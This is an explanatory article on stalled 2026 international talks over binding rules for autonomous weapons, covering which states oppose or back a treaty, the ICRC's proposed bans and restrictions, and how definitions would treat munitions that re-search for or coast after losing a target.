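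Yeni Şafak names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds Israel. According to the Los Angeles Times, the opponents want more freedom to develop such weapons. Although Ukrainian units use drones that finish attacks without a link to an operator, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), citing the Guardian.

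The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants specific rules on autonomous weapons as well as a general promise of human control. In August it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should include (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states during the conference to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Its statement after the conference, quoted by Anews, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants similar rules, including a ban on weapons that people can't meaningfully control. Three organisations argue in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that without a mandate to negotiate, the talks would stall while armies deploy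 the weapons.

The ICRC's proposal would affect the four responses differently. A munition that searched again for "a person" after losing one would be illegal everywhere. One that searched for any truck in a crowded town might count as unpredictable, because its operator couldn't know which truck it would hit. A narrow search for a single vehicle on an empty road would probably be legal with restrictions. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. A munition that coasts after losing a truck fits neither category well, because its path from then on is simple but nobody can predict at launch where it will lose the truck.

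A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover coasting, in which a munition that loses its target flies on to the last known position. Anews describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. A munition that coasts after losing a designated truck never selects a second target. If states adopt a definition like this, the new rules would cover a munition that searches again for any similar truck, but only existing rules would apply to one that coasts and hits a bus stop.
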